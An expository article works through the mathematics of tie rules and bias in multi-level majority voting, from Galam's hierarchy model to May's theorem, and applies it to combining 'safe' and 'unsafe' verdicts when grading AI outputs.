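# Tie-Breaking in Multi-Level Majority Voting, and Whether Safety Grading of AI Outputs Inherits Its Bias

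## What does it mean to combine many verdicts into one, and why do ties need a rule?

Multi-level majority voting turns many votes into one decision in stages. Voters form small groups, each group votes by majority, and each group's result counts as a single vote in the next round, until one result remains. People who test AI models for safety have a similar task. They collect many outputs (an output is one response of the model, or the record of one action), judge each "safe" or "unsafe", and want to combine these verdicts into one for the whole model.

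Suppose a tester has 16 outputs from a model, 11 safe and 5 unsafe, and sorts them into four batches of four. Batches A and B each contain two unsafe outputs, batch C contains one, and batch D contains none. The tester takes a majority vote within each batch, then a majority vote over the four batch verdicts. C and D are safe, by 3–1 and 4–0, while A and B split 2–2. If the tester counts a split as unsafe, A and B become unsafe, the batch verdicts also split 2–2, and the same rule makes the model unsafe. If the tester counts a split as safe, all four batches are safe and so is the model. A single vote over all 16 outputs would have given "safe" by 11 to 5.

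More lopsided cases are easy to build. If splits count as unsafe, four unsafe outputs out of 16 are enough to fail the model, provided two batches contain two each. If splits count as safe, the model can pass with twelve unsafe outputs, provided two batches are entirely unsafe and the other two split evenly.

### The terms

A grader, or judge, is a person or an AI model that gives a verdict on an output. Several graders voting on the same output form a panel. A batch is a set of different outputs whose verdicts are combined into one. A level is one round of combining. Its results become the votes in the next round, so the case above has two levels. A flat majority is a single majority vote over all the bottom-level verdicts. The philosopher Kit Fine (1972), in *Some Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Representative Decision on Two Alternatives*, called a rule "representative" if it applies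 simple majority repeatedly to its own results. *Galam's bottom-up hierarchical system and public debate model revisited* (Lanchier and Taylor, 2013) defines the simplest version, in which all groups have the same size s and there are N rounds, so the bottom level holds s^N votes. Four groups of four is s = 4 and N = 2.

A majority is more than half of the votes cast. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Robert's Rules of Order explains why "50 percent plus one" is the wrong definition. In a 9 to 8 vote, 9 is a majority of 17, although half of 17 plus one is 9½. A plurality is more votes than any other option has. With two labels and no abstentions, the plurality winner also has a majority, but this may not hold if graders can answer "unsure". Suppose four of nine graders vote safe, three vote unsafe and two are unsure. Safe has a plurality, but whether it has a majority depends on whether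 the unsure graders are counted. In *Complexities of Majority Voting*, Nicholas Miller (2015) distinguishes simple majority rule, which compares only the two sides, from absolute majority rule, which requires more than half of all the voters. Safe wins under the simple rule because 4 beats 3, but neither side wins under the absolute rule because 4 is less than half of 9.

A tie rule is the convention that decides the verdict when the votes split evenly.

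### A panel judges one fact, a batch holds several

Panels and batches both produce a list of verdicts and a count, so it is easy to apply an argument about one to the other, even when it does not hold there.

A panel of graders judges a single fact, whether the output is unsafe, and each grader can be wrong. The case for majority voting here is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates with an expert panel judging whether a technology is safe. If every panellist is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority is right more often than any single panellist, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. Three independent graders who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If graders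 do worse than chance, the majority is worse than any one of them, and graders who copy one another add little.

None of this applies to a batch of four outputs, because each verdict is about a different output. If three outputs are harmless and one contains working instructions for a nerve agent, a perfect grader reports three safe and one unsafe. A majority verdict of "safe" then corrects no mistake, because the grader made none. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the model's unsafe rate, the share of its outputs that are unsafe, but "safe" is still false of the dangerous output.

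A tie also means something different for a panel than for a batch. When a panel splits 2–2 on an output, the tester does not know whether that output is safe. When the graders are accurate and a batch splits 2–2, the tester knows that half of its outputs are unsafe. The batch is "undecided" only relative to a majority threshold that somebody chose. In the opening case, a flat majority clears a model that misbehaves in 5 of 16 outputs, nearly a third, which few testers would be happy with. The flat majority is a poor safety standard, but it is useful there as a baseline for measuring what levels and tie rules add.

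### May's theorem

Why use majority at all when there are two labels? The best-known answer is a theorem. Write +1 for a vote of "unsafe" and −1 for a vote of "safe", and let the group's result f be +1, −1 or 0, where 0 stands for a tie. The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording they are:

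- Universal domain. The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity. Reshuffling the votes among the voters leaves the result unchanged.
- Neutrality. Reversing every vote reverses the result, so that f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ).
- Positive responsiveness. If the result is "unsafe" or a tie, and some voters move towards "unsafe" while nobody moves the other way, the result is then "unsafe". One changed vote is therefore enough to break any tie.

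Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives a short proof in three steps. Anonymity means that only the counts matter. When the counts are equal, reversing every vote leaves them equal, so the result must be its own opposite, and only 0 is. If "unsafe" leads by one vote, the count is one changed vote away from a tie, because May lets voters abstain. Responsiveness therefore makes the result "unsafe", and further votes for "unsafe" keep it there. By neutrality, the same reasoning applies to "safe".

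Dropping any one condition allows other rules. In Hansen's examples, counting one person's vote twice violates only anonymity, requiring a two-thirds majority for one option violates only neutrality, and requiring unanimity violates only responsiveness.

### Why an even group cannot always decide

May's rule meets all four conditions partly because it can return a tie. A tester who has to decide whether to release a model may want a rule that always returns a label.

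Suppose a neutral rule returns "unsafe" when a group of four splits 2–2. If every vote is switched, the rule must now return "safe". But the split is still 2–2, so if the rule also ignores who cast which vote, it must return "unsafe" again, which is a contradiction.

Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, gives this argument for two voters and remarks that the result is so basic that it often goes without a name. Manning (2025), in *A tour of social choice theory*, draws the boundary. For an odd number of voters and no ties, majority is the only anonymous, neutral and responsive rule, and for an even number and no ties there is no such rule at all. (Manning's version of responsiveness is weaker than May's and requires only that extra support never hurts.)

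An odd-sized group avoids ties only when everyone votes. If one of five graders returns no usable verdict, the remaining four can tie. Odd-sized batches also do not prevent ties at the next level if the number of batches is even.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves a broader result that covers chess tournaments and sports leagues as well as votes. If swapping two tied contestants leaves the standings and all the supporting data unchanged, no rule that treats contestants alike can put one ahead of the other. The organiser must leave the tie standing or bring in something from outside, such as a coin flip, an alphabetical list or a seeding fixed beforehand. When graders split 2–2 and only the label counts are recorded, the tester has no evidence for breaking the tie. If graders also record how confident they are, or how severe the harm would be, the split may not be symmetric,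 and the tester can use that evidence to break it.

### A tie rule is a choice of quota

A quota is the number of "unsafe" votes needed to make the group's verdict "unsafe". Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules*, treat majority voting as one kind of quota rule. In a group of four, "ties go to unsafe" is a quota of 2 and "ties go to safe" is a quota of 3. In code, the two rules can differ by one character, with the first checking whether "unsafe" votes are `>=` half and the second whether they are `>` half.

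The impossibility also follows from the arithmetic of quotas. If "unsafe" needs q of n votes to win, "safe" needs n − q + 1, which is just enough to keep "unsafe" from reaching q. The rule treats the labels equally only when these two numbers match, which happens when q = (n + 1)/2. For five voters q is 3, but for four it is 2½, which is not a whole number of votes.

A tie rule matters more in small groups than in large ones, because even splits are more common and the rule changes the required share of votes more. The rule determines the quota, which is the number of "unsafe" votes a group needs to return "unsafe". With 100 voters, the choice is between 50 and 51. With four voters, it is between half the votes and three quarters of them, and with two voters, it is between a single objection and unanimity. Suppose the verdicts at a given level are independent and each is "unsafe" with probability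 u. A group of four then splits evenly with probability 6u²(1 − u)², which is 26% at u = 0.3. At that value, the group's verdict is "unsafe" 35% of the time under a quota of 2 and 8% of the time under a quota of 3.

A lopsided quota may be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the presumption of innocence in a jury trial as an example, and a tester who thinks it worse to miss an unsafe output than to flag a safe one has a similar reason to favour one side. But that is a reason to set the quota according to how bad each error is, and it would be a coincidence if the tie rule always produced that quota.

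### The usual tie rules

When a vote is tied, assemblies often keep things as they are. Article 122 of Kenya's constitution (Kenya Law Reform Commission, *Voting in Parliament*) gives the Speaker no vote and treats a tied question as lost. Such rules reflect the idea that change should need a majority. In *Sociophysics*, the physicist Serge Galam (2008) builds the same default into a model of voting hierarchies, and Lanchier and Taylor call this principle social inertia.

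In safety grading the status quo is harder to identify. It is presumably "safe" for a model already in use and arguably "unsafe" for one awaiting release. A designer can instead assign every tie to one fixed label. The designer may choose that label because one kind of error does more harm than the other. The choice may also be arbitrary, such as alphabetical order, which puts "safe" ahead of "unsafe". Evaluation software has to break ties somehow, even if nobody thought about the rule.

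A chair's casting vote avoids deadlock without favouring either option in advance. As Miller points out, it breaks anonymity instead of neutrality. Convention removes much of the chair's freedom. Parliament of Australia's *The Speaker's vote* lists three principles from the British House of Commons: vote for further discussion where possible, otherwise take no decision without a majority, and leave a bill in its existing form. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, explains that an impartial Speaker should not create a majority where none existed. A Speaker who follows these principles is applying something close to a status-quo rule. In a batch, the equivalent of a chair would be one designated output, such as the first on the list, so the verdict would depend on the list's order.

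Breaking a tie with a coin flip gives both labels the same chance, and Miller accepts that it preserves anonymity and neutrality in a generalised sense. But grading the same outputs twice can then produce different verdicts.

Finally, the group can decline to decide, which avoids claiming a majority that doesn't exist. In November 2000 the Australian House tied on a motion dissenting from a ruling by Speaker Andrew. Members had complained that the bells calling them to vote rang for one minute instead of four. According to the Parliament of Australia, Andrew gave no casting vote and put the question again. A tester can likewise collect more verdicts, but if the tie remains, the next level needs a rule for votes that are neither "safe" nor "unsafe".

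Applied at both levels to the 16 outputs of the opening case, these rules give the following results.

| Tie rule | Final verdict | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to unsafe | Unsafe | Neutrality |
| Ties to safe | Safe | Neutrality |
| One designated vote decides | Unsafe only if the designated outputs in A and B are both unsafe and the designated batch is A or B | Anonymity |
| Coin flip | Unsafe with probability 1/8 | The same result every time for the same votes |
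| No decision | Safe by 2–0 if undecided batches drop out; undecided if a label needs more than half of all four | A verdict in every case |

The probability is 1/8 because the coins for A and B must both land on "unsafe", and then a third coin at the top level must too.

Parliamentary tie rules are used in bodies where everyone can see that the vote was tied. In a hierarchy of votes, a tied group sends up an ordinary verdict, which nobody at the next level can distinguish from a unanimous one. If every level uses the same default to break ties, that default enters the count again at each level. A rule that looks harmless in one group of four might therefore grow into a bias at the top, which can be checked mathematically. Whether this could happen in safety grading of AI models is a factual question about how graders combine their verdicts.

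## How can a tie rule repeated at every level decide the final verdict?

In 1986 Serge Galam described a voting hierarchy in which the party already in power almost always wins the presidency with the support of only a quarter of the members, provided there are enough levels. Members vote honestly in small groups, and each group follows its majority, except that a tied group sides with the party in power. *The drastic outcomes from voting alliances in three-party bottom-up democratic voting* (Galam, 2013) reviews this model and its 1990 successor.

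A share p of the members supports party A and the rest support party B. Members are split at random into groups of r, and each group elects a representative. The representatives are grouped and vote in the same way at each level until a single president remains. Nobody changes sides or chooses a group tactically.

The procedure comes from physics. Galam (1999), in *Application of Statistical Physics to Politics*, compares it with the renormalization group, in which physicists replace a small block of magnetic atoms with one representative atom, repeat the replacement, and see which features of the material survive. In the voting hierarchy, the representative is a person with a vote rather than a calculating device, and there are only a few rounds.

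Groups on the same level share no members, so if the votes at the bottom are independent, the votes at every higher level are independent too, and all votes on the same level have the same probability of going to A. The model can therefore be described by one probability per level and a single function, or map, that turns A's probability at one level into A's probability at the next.

Toth and Galam (2021) explain in *Deviations from the Majority* that the same map also describes a public debate in which people meet in random groups, everyone in a group adopts the majority's opinion, and the population reshuffles and talks again. A round of debate changes the shares just as a level of the hierarchy does. Much of the later mathematics is about debates, but its tipping points also hold for hierarchies.

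### Groups of three

A group of three elects a representative from A if it splits 3–0 or 2–1 in A's favour. The first has probability p³. The second has probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three members can be the dissenter. So

p' = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If 40% of the votes go to A at one level, 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2% go to A at the next. To see where repeated voting leads, subtract p from both sides and factor:

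p' − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The first two factors are positive for any share strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign depends on 2p − 1. A's share falls if it is below one half, the tipping point, and rises if it is above. It stays the same only at 0, one half and 1.

Groups of three thus exaggerate a majority without changing which side has it. Galam's example starts A at 45%. After seven levels A has 2% of the votes, and after eight it has less than a tenth of one percent. Eight levels require 3⁸ = 6,561 voters at the bottom. With fewer levels, the smaller party has a real chance of winning by luck.

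### Groups of four, with ties going to the ruling party

When a group of four splits 2–2, B wins as the party in power. A therefore needs three or four votes out of four:

p' = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) = 4p³ − 3p⁴.

Lanchier and Taylor factor the corresponding equation, which can be written as

p' − p = p(1 − p)(3p² − p − 1).

The sign now depends on the quadratic, whose roots are (1 − √13)/6 and (1 + √13)/6. The first is negative, so it cannot be a share of votes. The second is about 0.768, so A loses ground at every level if its share is below 76.8% and gains if it is above. B therefore gains ground with any share above 23.2%. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes the tie rule as splitting the tipping point at 50% into two, one above and one below. These are the same point, expressed as A's share of the votes or as B's.

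Galam (2005), *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations*, contains errors in two formulas, so its formulas are worth recomputing before use. For B's chance of winning a group of four, the paper prints p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 2p²(1 − p)². This gives 0.74 at p = 0.7, but A's chance is 0.65 and the two must add up to 1. The correct expression is (1 − p)⁴ + 4p(1 − p)³ + 6p²(1 − p)². The formula for general group sizes also has 1 + p where it needs 1 − p. Neither error affects the tipping point.

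### How 70% turns into nothing

The same paper starts party A with 70% of the members and gives its share at the next six levels as 66%, 57%, 42%, 20%, 3% and 0%. (The first figure is really 65.2%.) A's share falls to 0% after six votes, even though each vote looked like majority rule.

In the first vote, A has 70% support and wins 24% of groups by 4–0 and 41% by 3–1. B wins a majority in only 8% of groups, and the other 26% are tied. Because every tie goes to B, A gets only 65% of the seats at the next level, even though it wins about eight times as many groups outright as B does.

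The table separates the effect of majority voting from the effect of the tie rule. The second column gives the share A would have if a fair coin settled each tie. The third gives the number of percentage points A loses because B wins all ties instead of half of them.

| A's share of the votes | A's next share with coin flips | Points lost to the tie rule | A's actual next share |
|---|---|---|---|
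| 70.0% | 78.4% | 13.2 | 65.2% |
| 65.2% | 72.1% | 15.5 | 56.6% |
| 56.6% | 59.8% | 18.1 | 41.7% |
| 41.7% | 37.7% | 17.7 | 20.0% |
| 20.0% | 10.4% | 7.7 | 2.7% |
| 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.01% |

A has a majority in each of the first three votes, so its share would have grown each time if coin flips had broken the ties. The tie rule takes away more than this gain, and the loss increases as the two sides draw level, because close contests produce more ties. About 26% of groups tie when A's share is 70%, and about 36% tie when it is 57%.

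The third vote reduces A's share to 42%. Once A is below one half, majority voting itself lowers its share further, so B would have stayed on course to win even if the organisation had switched to a fair tie rule at this point. Settling ties by coin flip, for example, would still have reduced A's share to 38% at the next vote. The last falls are steep because A needs at least three votes out of four when very few votes are for A. When A's share is 2.7%, a group of four gives it that many votes only about 8 times in 100,000.

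### Ties that favour one side only some of the time

A tie rule need not always favour the same label. Galam (2024), in *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics*, lets a tied group choose A with probability k and B with probability 1 − k. For groups of four the map becomes

p' = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 6k p²(1 − p)².

B wins every tie when k = 0, and A wins every tie when k = 1. Intermediate values can represent a mixture of habits. Galam, in *Heterogeneous believes, segregation and extremism in the making of public opinions*, interprets k as the average of the biases that people with different beliefs bring to a tied discussion. For any even group size r, A's probability of winning is the probability that A gets at least r/2 + 1 votes plus k times the probability that A gets exactly r/2.

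A fair coin, k = 1/2, makes the last term 3p²(1 − p)². Multiplying everything out gives

4p³ − 3p⁴ + 3p² − 6p³ + 3p⁴ = 3p² − 2p³,

which is the map for groups of three. The reason is simple. Take a group of four and ignore one member chosen at random. If the group was split 4–0 or 3–1, the remaining three have the same majority as before. If it was split 2–2, they are split 2–1, and each side is equally likely to have the 2. Flipping a coin at a tie therefore has the same effect as throwing away one random vote. Toth and Galam use the general version: an even group of r with coin flips behaves like an odd group of r − 1.

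This gives a cleaner way to write the change from one level to the next:

p' − p = p(1 − p) × [(2p − 1) − 3(1 − 2k)p(1 − p)].

Inside the square brackets, 2p − 1 is the push that A gets from having a majority, and the other term is the pull of the tie rule. A tips over where the two are equal. Solving for that point gives Galam's formula,

p = (1 − 6k + √(13 − 36k + 36k²)) / (6(1 − 2k)),

with 1/2 as the value at k = 1/2, where the fraction itself is undefined. If A wins none of the ties, its tipping point is 77%. If it wins a quarter of them, the tipping point is exactly two thirds. At k = 0.45, a coin most people would not notice was unfair, it is still 54%. And if A wins every tie, it needs only 23%.

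### Pairs have no tipping point

Groups of two are the extreme case, because a pair that disagrees is always tied. The 2013 paper gives the map as p' = p² + 2kp(1 − p), and subtracting p leaves

p' − p = (2k − 1)p(1 − p).

From any starting share strictly between 0 and 1, A loses ground if k is below 1/2 and gains ground if k is above 1/2. With a fair coin (k = 1/2), A's share stays the same on average at every level.

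How many levels this takes depends on how far k is from 0.5. With k = 0.6, a party that starts with 10% of the votes has 43% after ten levels. The paper prints 85%, which is the value for k = 0.7. Galam points out that a party starting with one supporter in a thousand needs about forty levels to reach 64%, and no real hierarchy has that many.

With k = 0, A wins a pair only if both votes are for A, so A wins the top only if every vote at the bottom is for A. Gärtner and Zehmakan (2019) make the same point in *Phase Transition in Democratic Opinion Dynamics* about debates in pairs, where one opponent of a reform is enough to eventually turn the whole society against it. If a tester combined safety verdicts in pairs and counted ties as unsafe, a single unsafe output would fail the model. If ties counted as safe, the model would pass unless every output was unsafe. Neither rule is a majority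 vote, whether or not it is a good safety standard.

### Larger groups

Galam's *Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry* lists the tipping points for groups of two to six. The tipping point is 50% for groups of three and five, 77% for groups of four, and 65% for groups of six. Solving the same equation for larger even groups gives their tipping points.

| Group size | Tipping point for the label that loses ties | Tipping point for the label that wins ties | Chance of a tie when votes are 50–50 |
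|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none below 100% | none above 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 38% |
| 6 | 65% | 35% | 31% |
| 8 | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| 10 | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| 100 | 50.6% | 49.4% | 8% |

Gärtner and Zehmakan proved that the tipping point for the disfavoured label falls as groups grow from one even size to the next. Ties also become rarer, as *Percolation and Galam Theory of Minority Opinion Spreading* notes, but the chance of a tie (last column) falls more slowly than the bias, measured as the tipping point's distance from 50%. Between groups of four and groups of ten, the chance of a tie drops by about a third, while the bias drops from 27 points to 8.

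The rest comes from majority voting itself, which amplifies a lead more in larger groups. Near an even split, one extra percentage point of support becomes 1.5 extra points at the next level in groups of three and about 2.5 in groups of nine. Toth and Galam show that this factor grows roughly as √(2r/π), where r is the group size. A party that starts at 40% falls to 35% after one level in groups of three and to 27% in groups of nine. So a small lead is enough to offset the tie rule's bias in a large group.

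Since odd groups have no ties, adding one member to every group can reverse the result. The 2013 paper compares four hierarchies in which A starts with 65%. A is sure to win from the fifth level with groups of three, and from the fourth with groups of five. B is sure to win from the fifth level with groups of four. B also wins with groups of six, but it takes nine levels because 65% is only just below the tipping point.

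Group sizes are often mixed in practice. A tester who wants batches of three and has 64 outputs, for instance, will have one left over. Suppose that a fraction a of the groups are pairs, the rest are threes, and B wins the ties. For this mixture Galam finds a tipping point for A of

1 / (2(1 − a)).

In the debate version, a is the fraction of people who are in pairs, but in a hierarchy it is the fraction of groups that are pairs, because each group sends up one vote whatever its size. The tipping point is one half with no pairs, 56% with 10% pairs, and 100% with 50% pairs, so at 50% the groups of three no longer protect A at all. A broader mixture, with 20% each of sizes one to four and 10% each of five and six, has a tipping point of 74%. In that mixture, A falls from 70% to nothing in eleven rounds, compared with six when all groups have four members.

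### How many levels it takes

The tipping point determines who wins after infinitely many levels, but real hierarchies have only a handful. Their outcome depends on how fast a share moves away from the tipping point, which depends on the slope of the map there. For groups of four with ties against A, the slope is 12p²(1 − p), which is 1.64 at p = 0.768. A gap of one percentage point becomes 1.64 points at the next level, 2.7 at the one after, and about 12 after five levels, which require 1,024 votes at the bottom.

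Galam uses the slope to ask a practical question: given n levels, how much support does A need? If the map were a straight line through the tipping point c with slope s, A's share would hit zero after n levels when it started at

c(1 − s⁻ⁿ),

and it would hit 100% when it started s⁻ⁿ higher. Below the lower threshold A is supposed to lose for certain, and above the upper one it is supposed to win for certain. In between, either party can win.

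| Levels of groups of four | A loses below | A wins above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 82% |
| 4 | 66% | 80% |
| 5 | 70% | 79% |
| 6 | 73% | 78% |
| 7 | 74% | 77% |

The undecided zone shrinks from 23 points at three levels to about 3 points at seven, mostly because its lower end rises. Extra levels therefore help a party with 85% support only a little, but they greatly reduce the chances of a party with 65%.

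"For certain" is too strong, because the map is not a straight line and flattens out near 0% and 100%. Under the exact map, after three levels, A still wins 5% of the time when starting from 59% and loses 6% of the time when starting from 82%. Galam acknowledges this in his 1999 paper, saying that the lower threshold fits one more level and the upper threshold two more. This matches the exact map, which gives A about a 0.05% chance of winning after four levels from 59%, and a 99.7% chance after five levels from 82%.

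The tie rule makes a small minority die out faster when it is A than when it is B. If A has a small share p, its share at the next level is about 4p³, because it needs three of the four votes in a group. If B has a small share b, its share at the next level is about 6b², because it needs only two. From a starting share of 5%, A drops to about 0.05% in one level and B to about 1.4%.

Once a side is well below its tipping point, it is eliminated within very few levels. Gärtner and Zehmakan prove a matching result for debates in a population of n people. When people debate in equal-sized groups of three or more, and the starting share is clearly to one side of the tipping point, the time to reach full agreement grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of n, compared with the logarithm of n when they debate in pairs.

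### The view from the top

Galam and Wonczak simulated this kind of voting in *Dictatorship from majority rule voting* (2000), and Galam's 2008 review reproduces four of the runs. Each run has 16,384 voters at the bottom and seven rounds of voting in groups of four, with ties decided against the majority party. When that party starts with 52.17% of the voters, it has no representatives left three levels up. With 68.62%, its representatives last about one level longer. It still loses the presidency in the third run, but wins in the fourth, where it starts with 77.05%.

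The review gives the third starting share as 76.07%, but its figures for the other side (23.03%) and for the difference from the fourth run (0.08 points) both fit 76.97%. After seven rounds, the map gives the majority party about an 83% chance of winning from 76.97% and about 85% from 77.05%. The different outcomes of these two runs were therefore mostly luck, although Galam attributes the change of president to the tiny increase in starting share. The first two runs are better evidence, since the map predicts near-certain defeat in both.

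Galam also points out that in the run with 68.62%, the president sees only supporters of the ruling party at the two levels immediately below, even though more than two thirds of the members oppose it. The votes that reach the president don't show this opposition, and the same can happen in any system that passes up only the winner.

Galam offers this as a partial explanation for the sudden collapse of the Eastern European communist parties. Internal opposition could have grown for decades without changing a single leader, and then crossed the threshold. The paper contains no data on votes inside those parties, so this remains a suggestion. The arithmetic holds even if the historical explanation is wrong, and a grade computed in the same way could stay at "safe" while a model's unsafe rate rose from 10% to 50%.

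Galam and Wonczak also let some members abstain, and report that this also drastically affects the asymmetry of the threshold. Contrarians, who vote against their own group's majority, can bring the two tipping points back together.

### Sixty-four outputs

Suppose a model's outputs are unsafe with probability u = 0.4, independently of one another, and the graders make no mistakes. A tester collects 64 outputs and sorts them at random into 16 batches of four. The 16 batch verdicts form four groups of four, and the four group verdicts decide the grade.

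If ties go to unsafe, a batch is unsafe when it contains at least two unsafe outputs. The chance of none is 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 and the chance of exactly one is 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³ = 0.3456, so the batch verdict is "unsafe" with probability

1 − 0.1296 − 0.3456 = 0.525.

After one level, most batches are already graded unsafe, although only a minority of outputs are unsafe. Putting 0.525 into the same formula gives 0.724 at the second level, and putting 0.724 in gives 0.933 at the third, so the model fails 93% of the time.

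If ties go to safe, a batch of four is graded unsafe only when at least three of its outputs are unsafe. The probability of an unsafe grade is 4 × 0.4³ × 0.6 + 0.4⁴ = 0.179 at the first level, 0.020 at the second and 0.00003 at the third. The same model therefore fails about once in 32,000 gradings.

A flat majority vote over the 64 outputs returns "unsafe" 4.0% of the time if a 32–32 split counts as safe, and 6.7% of the time if it counts as unsafe. The choice of tie rule therefore changes the rate of "unsafe" verdicts by less than three percentage points in one large vote, compared with 93 points when the rule is applied at three levels of small votes.

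Other unsafe rates give the following chances that the final verdict is "unsafe". In the flat majority, a tie counts as safe.

| Unsafe rate u | Three levels, ties to unsafe | Three levels, coin flips | Three levels, ties to safe | Flat majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 4% | 0% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 20% | 0.003% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 50% | 0.3% | 45% |
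| 0.6 | 100% | 80% | 7% | 93% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 96% | 42% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 99.7% | 89% | 100% |

The row for 0.3 is Galam's run from 70%, stopped after three levels and tracking the 30% share instead. The unsafe share rises from 30% to 35%, then 43%, then 58%. The coin-flip column favors neither label but still differs from the flat majority, so levels have some effect of their own. At u = 0.4, that effect adds 16 points, while the tie rule adds another 73.

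Both tie rules agree with a flat majority when the unsafe rate is close enough to 0 or 1. At intermediate rates, they err in opposite directions. At u = 0.6, where most outputs are unsafe, a flat majority fails the model 93% of the time, but three levels of voting with ties counted as safe pass it 93% of the time.

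## Does voting in levels distort the result even when ties cannot occur?

If every output gets a verdict, a batch of three cannot tie. A tester who sorts 27 outputs into nine batches of three, and keeps voting in threes until one verdict remains, therefore needs no tie rule. The final verdict can still differ from a single majority vote over all 27 outputs.

### A 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote go up as the same verdict

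Suppose each output is unsafe with probability u = 0.4, independently of the others, and the graders make no mistakes. The formula for groups of three then gives an "unsafe" verdict with probability 35.2% at the first level, 28.4% at the second and 19.7% at the third. The same series appears in Galam (2016), *Geometric Vulnerability of Democratic Institutions Against Lobbying*. A flat majority vote on 27 outputs gives an "unsafe" verdict only if at least 14 are unsafe, which has probability 14.5%. This model produces mostly safe outputs, so an "unsafe" verdict is an error, and voting in levels makes it about five percentage points more likely.

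The error comes from the margins that each level throws away. Take nine outputs in three batches, two of which split 2–1 for "unsafe" while the third is entirely safe. Five of the nine outputs are safe, but "unsafe" wins by two batches to one, because a 3–0 batch counts no more than a 2–1 batch. There are 126 ways to place four unsafe outputs among nine positions, and Galam finds that 27 of them produce this reversal. By symmetry, 27 of the 126 placements of five unsafe outputs produce a "safe" verdict. The two kinds of reversal do not cancel, because at u = 0.4 a sample with four unsafe outputs is one and a half times as likely as a sample with five. The difference between two levels of threes and a flat majority of nine is

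27u⁴(1 − u)⁴(1 − 2u),

which is 1.8 points at u = 0.4 and zero at u = 0.5.

A third level makes reversals more common. Lanchier and Taylor derived a general formula for the case where the number of votes on each side is fixed and only their placement is random. For 27 outputs grouped in threes, the chances of a reversal are as follows.

| Unsafe outputs out of 27 | Random sortings that end in "unsafe" |
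|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 0% |
| 8 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 11 | 9% |
| 12 | 21% |
| 13 | 39% |
| 14 | 61% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 20 or more | 100% |

Under a flat majority, the chance of an "unsafe" verdict would jump from 0% to 100% between 13 and 14 unsafe votes. At u = 0.4, voting in levels turns a safe majority into an "unsafe" verdict in 9% of gradings and an unsafe majority into a "safe" verdict in 4%. It therefore raises the rate of "unsafe" verdicts by only five percentage points, but the two methods disagree in 13% of gradings.

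### Direct and indirect majorities

Condorcet's jury theorem applies directly to a panel. It also applies to a sample of outputs if the question is whether more than half of all the model's outputs are unsafe, because each sampled output is then one piece of evidence about that question. Let ε denote the probability that any one vote is right.

In 1989 P. J. Boland, and Boland with Proschan and Tong, compared a single vote with a two-stage vote under Condorcet's assumptions, using odd group sizes. The single vote was more likely to be right, according to *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021), which extends the result to any number of levels with equal, odd groups. For every ε between one half and 1, where ε is each voter's probability of being right, a direct majority vote is more likely to be right than the hierarchy. When ε is below one half, the direct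 vote is more likely to be wrong than the hierarchy.

The reason is that a flat majority exaggerates a lead more strongly. Near an even split, one extra percentage point of support adds 3.4 points to the chance of winning after three levels of threes, but 4.2 points in a flat vote of 27. The gap widens with more levels. Galam noticed that five levels of threes, with 243 votes, perform about as well as a flat majority of 81, and suggested that a hierarchy might always match a flat vote a third of its size. This cannot hold, because N levels multiply a small lead by 1.5^N, which a flat majority achieves with about 1.57 × 2.25^N votes. A flat vote therefore needs about 91 votes to match five levels with 243, but only about 1,030 to match eight levels with 6,561.

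Accuracy also depends on how the voters are grouped. Böttcher and Kernell proved that, in large electorates, a two-level vote is least accurate when the number of groups equals the number of voters in each group. Boland had conjectured that many small groups do better than a few large ones, but the advantage can be tiny. With 27 outputs at u = 0.4, the vote returns "unsafe" about 17.5% of the time with either nine batches of three or three batches of nine, and the nine small batches are more accurate by 0.02 percentage points.

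Direct voting can lose its advantage when groups differ and some members don't vote. In an example from Böttcher and Kernell, two groups have three active voters each, who are right with probability ε, and a third group has five, who are right with probability 1 − ε. At ε = 0.9, the hierarchy is right about 95% of the time, compared with 68% for the direct vote, because the third group has one of three votes in the hierarchy but five of eleven in the flat count. Something similar could happen if graders often returned no verdict on one topic. A flat count would give that topic less weight, while counting it as a separate batch would preserve its weight.

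### Eight well-placed votes out of 27

So far chance has decided which outputs share a batch. If a person decides, the range of possible verdicts is much wider.

*Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with nine voters in three groups: voters 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. Voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support policy B, so A wins two groups to one. If voters 5 and 9 swap votes, A still has five supporters but loses two groups to one. Anonymity therefore holds within each group but fails for the procedure as a whole. May's theorem makes some such failure unavoidable, because flat majority is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and responsive for an odd number of voters.

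Bartholdi and colleagues point out that voting in levels still treats voters equally in a weaker sense. They call a rule equitable if, for any two voters, some reshuffling of the whole electorate puts one in the other's place without ever changing a result. Voting in equal-sized groups is equitable because swapping whole groups, or members within a group, never changes the result. Every position therefore has the same influence, although some combinations of positions have far more influence than others of the same size.

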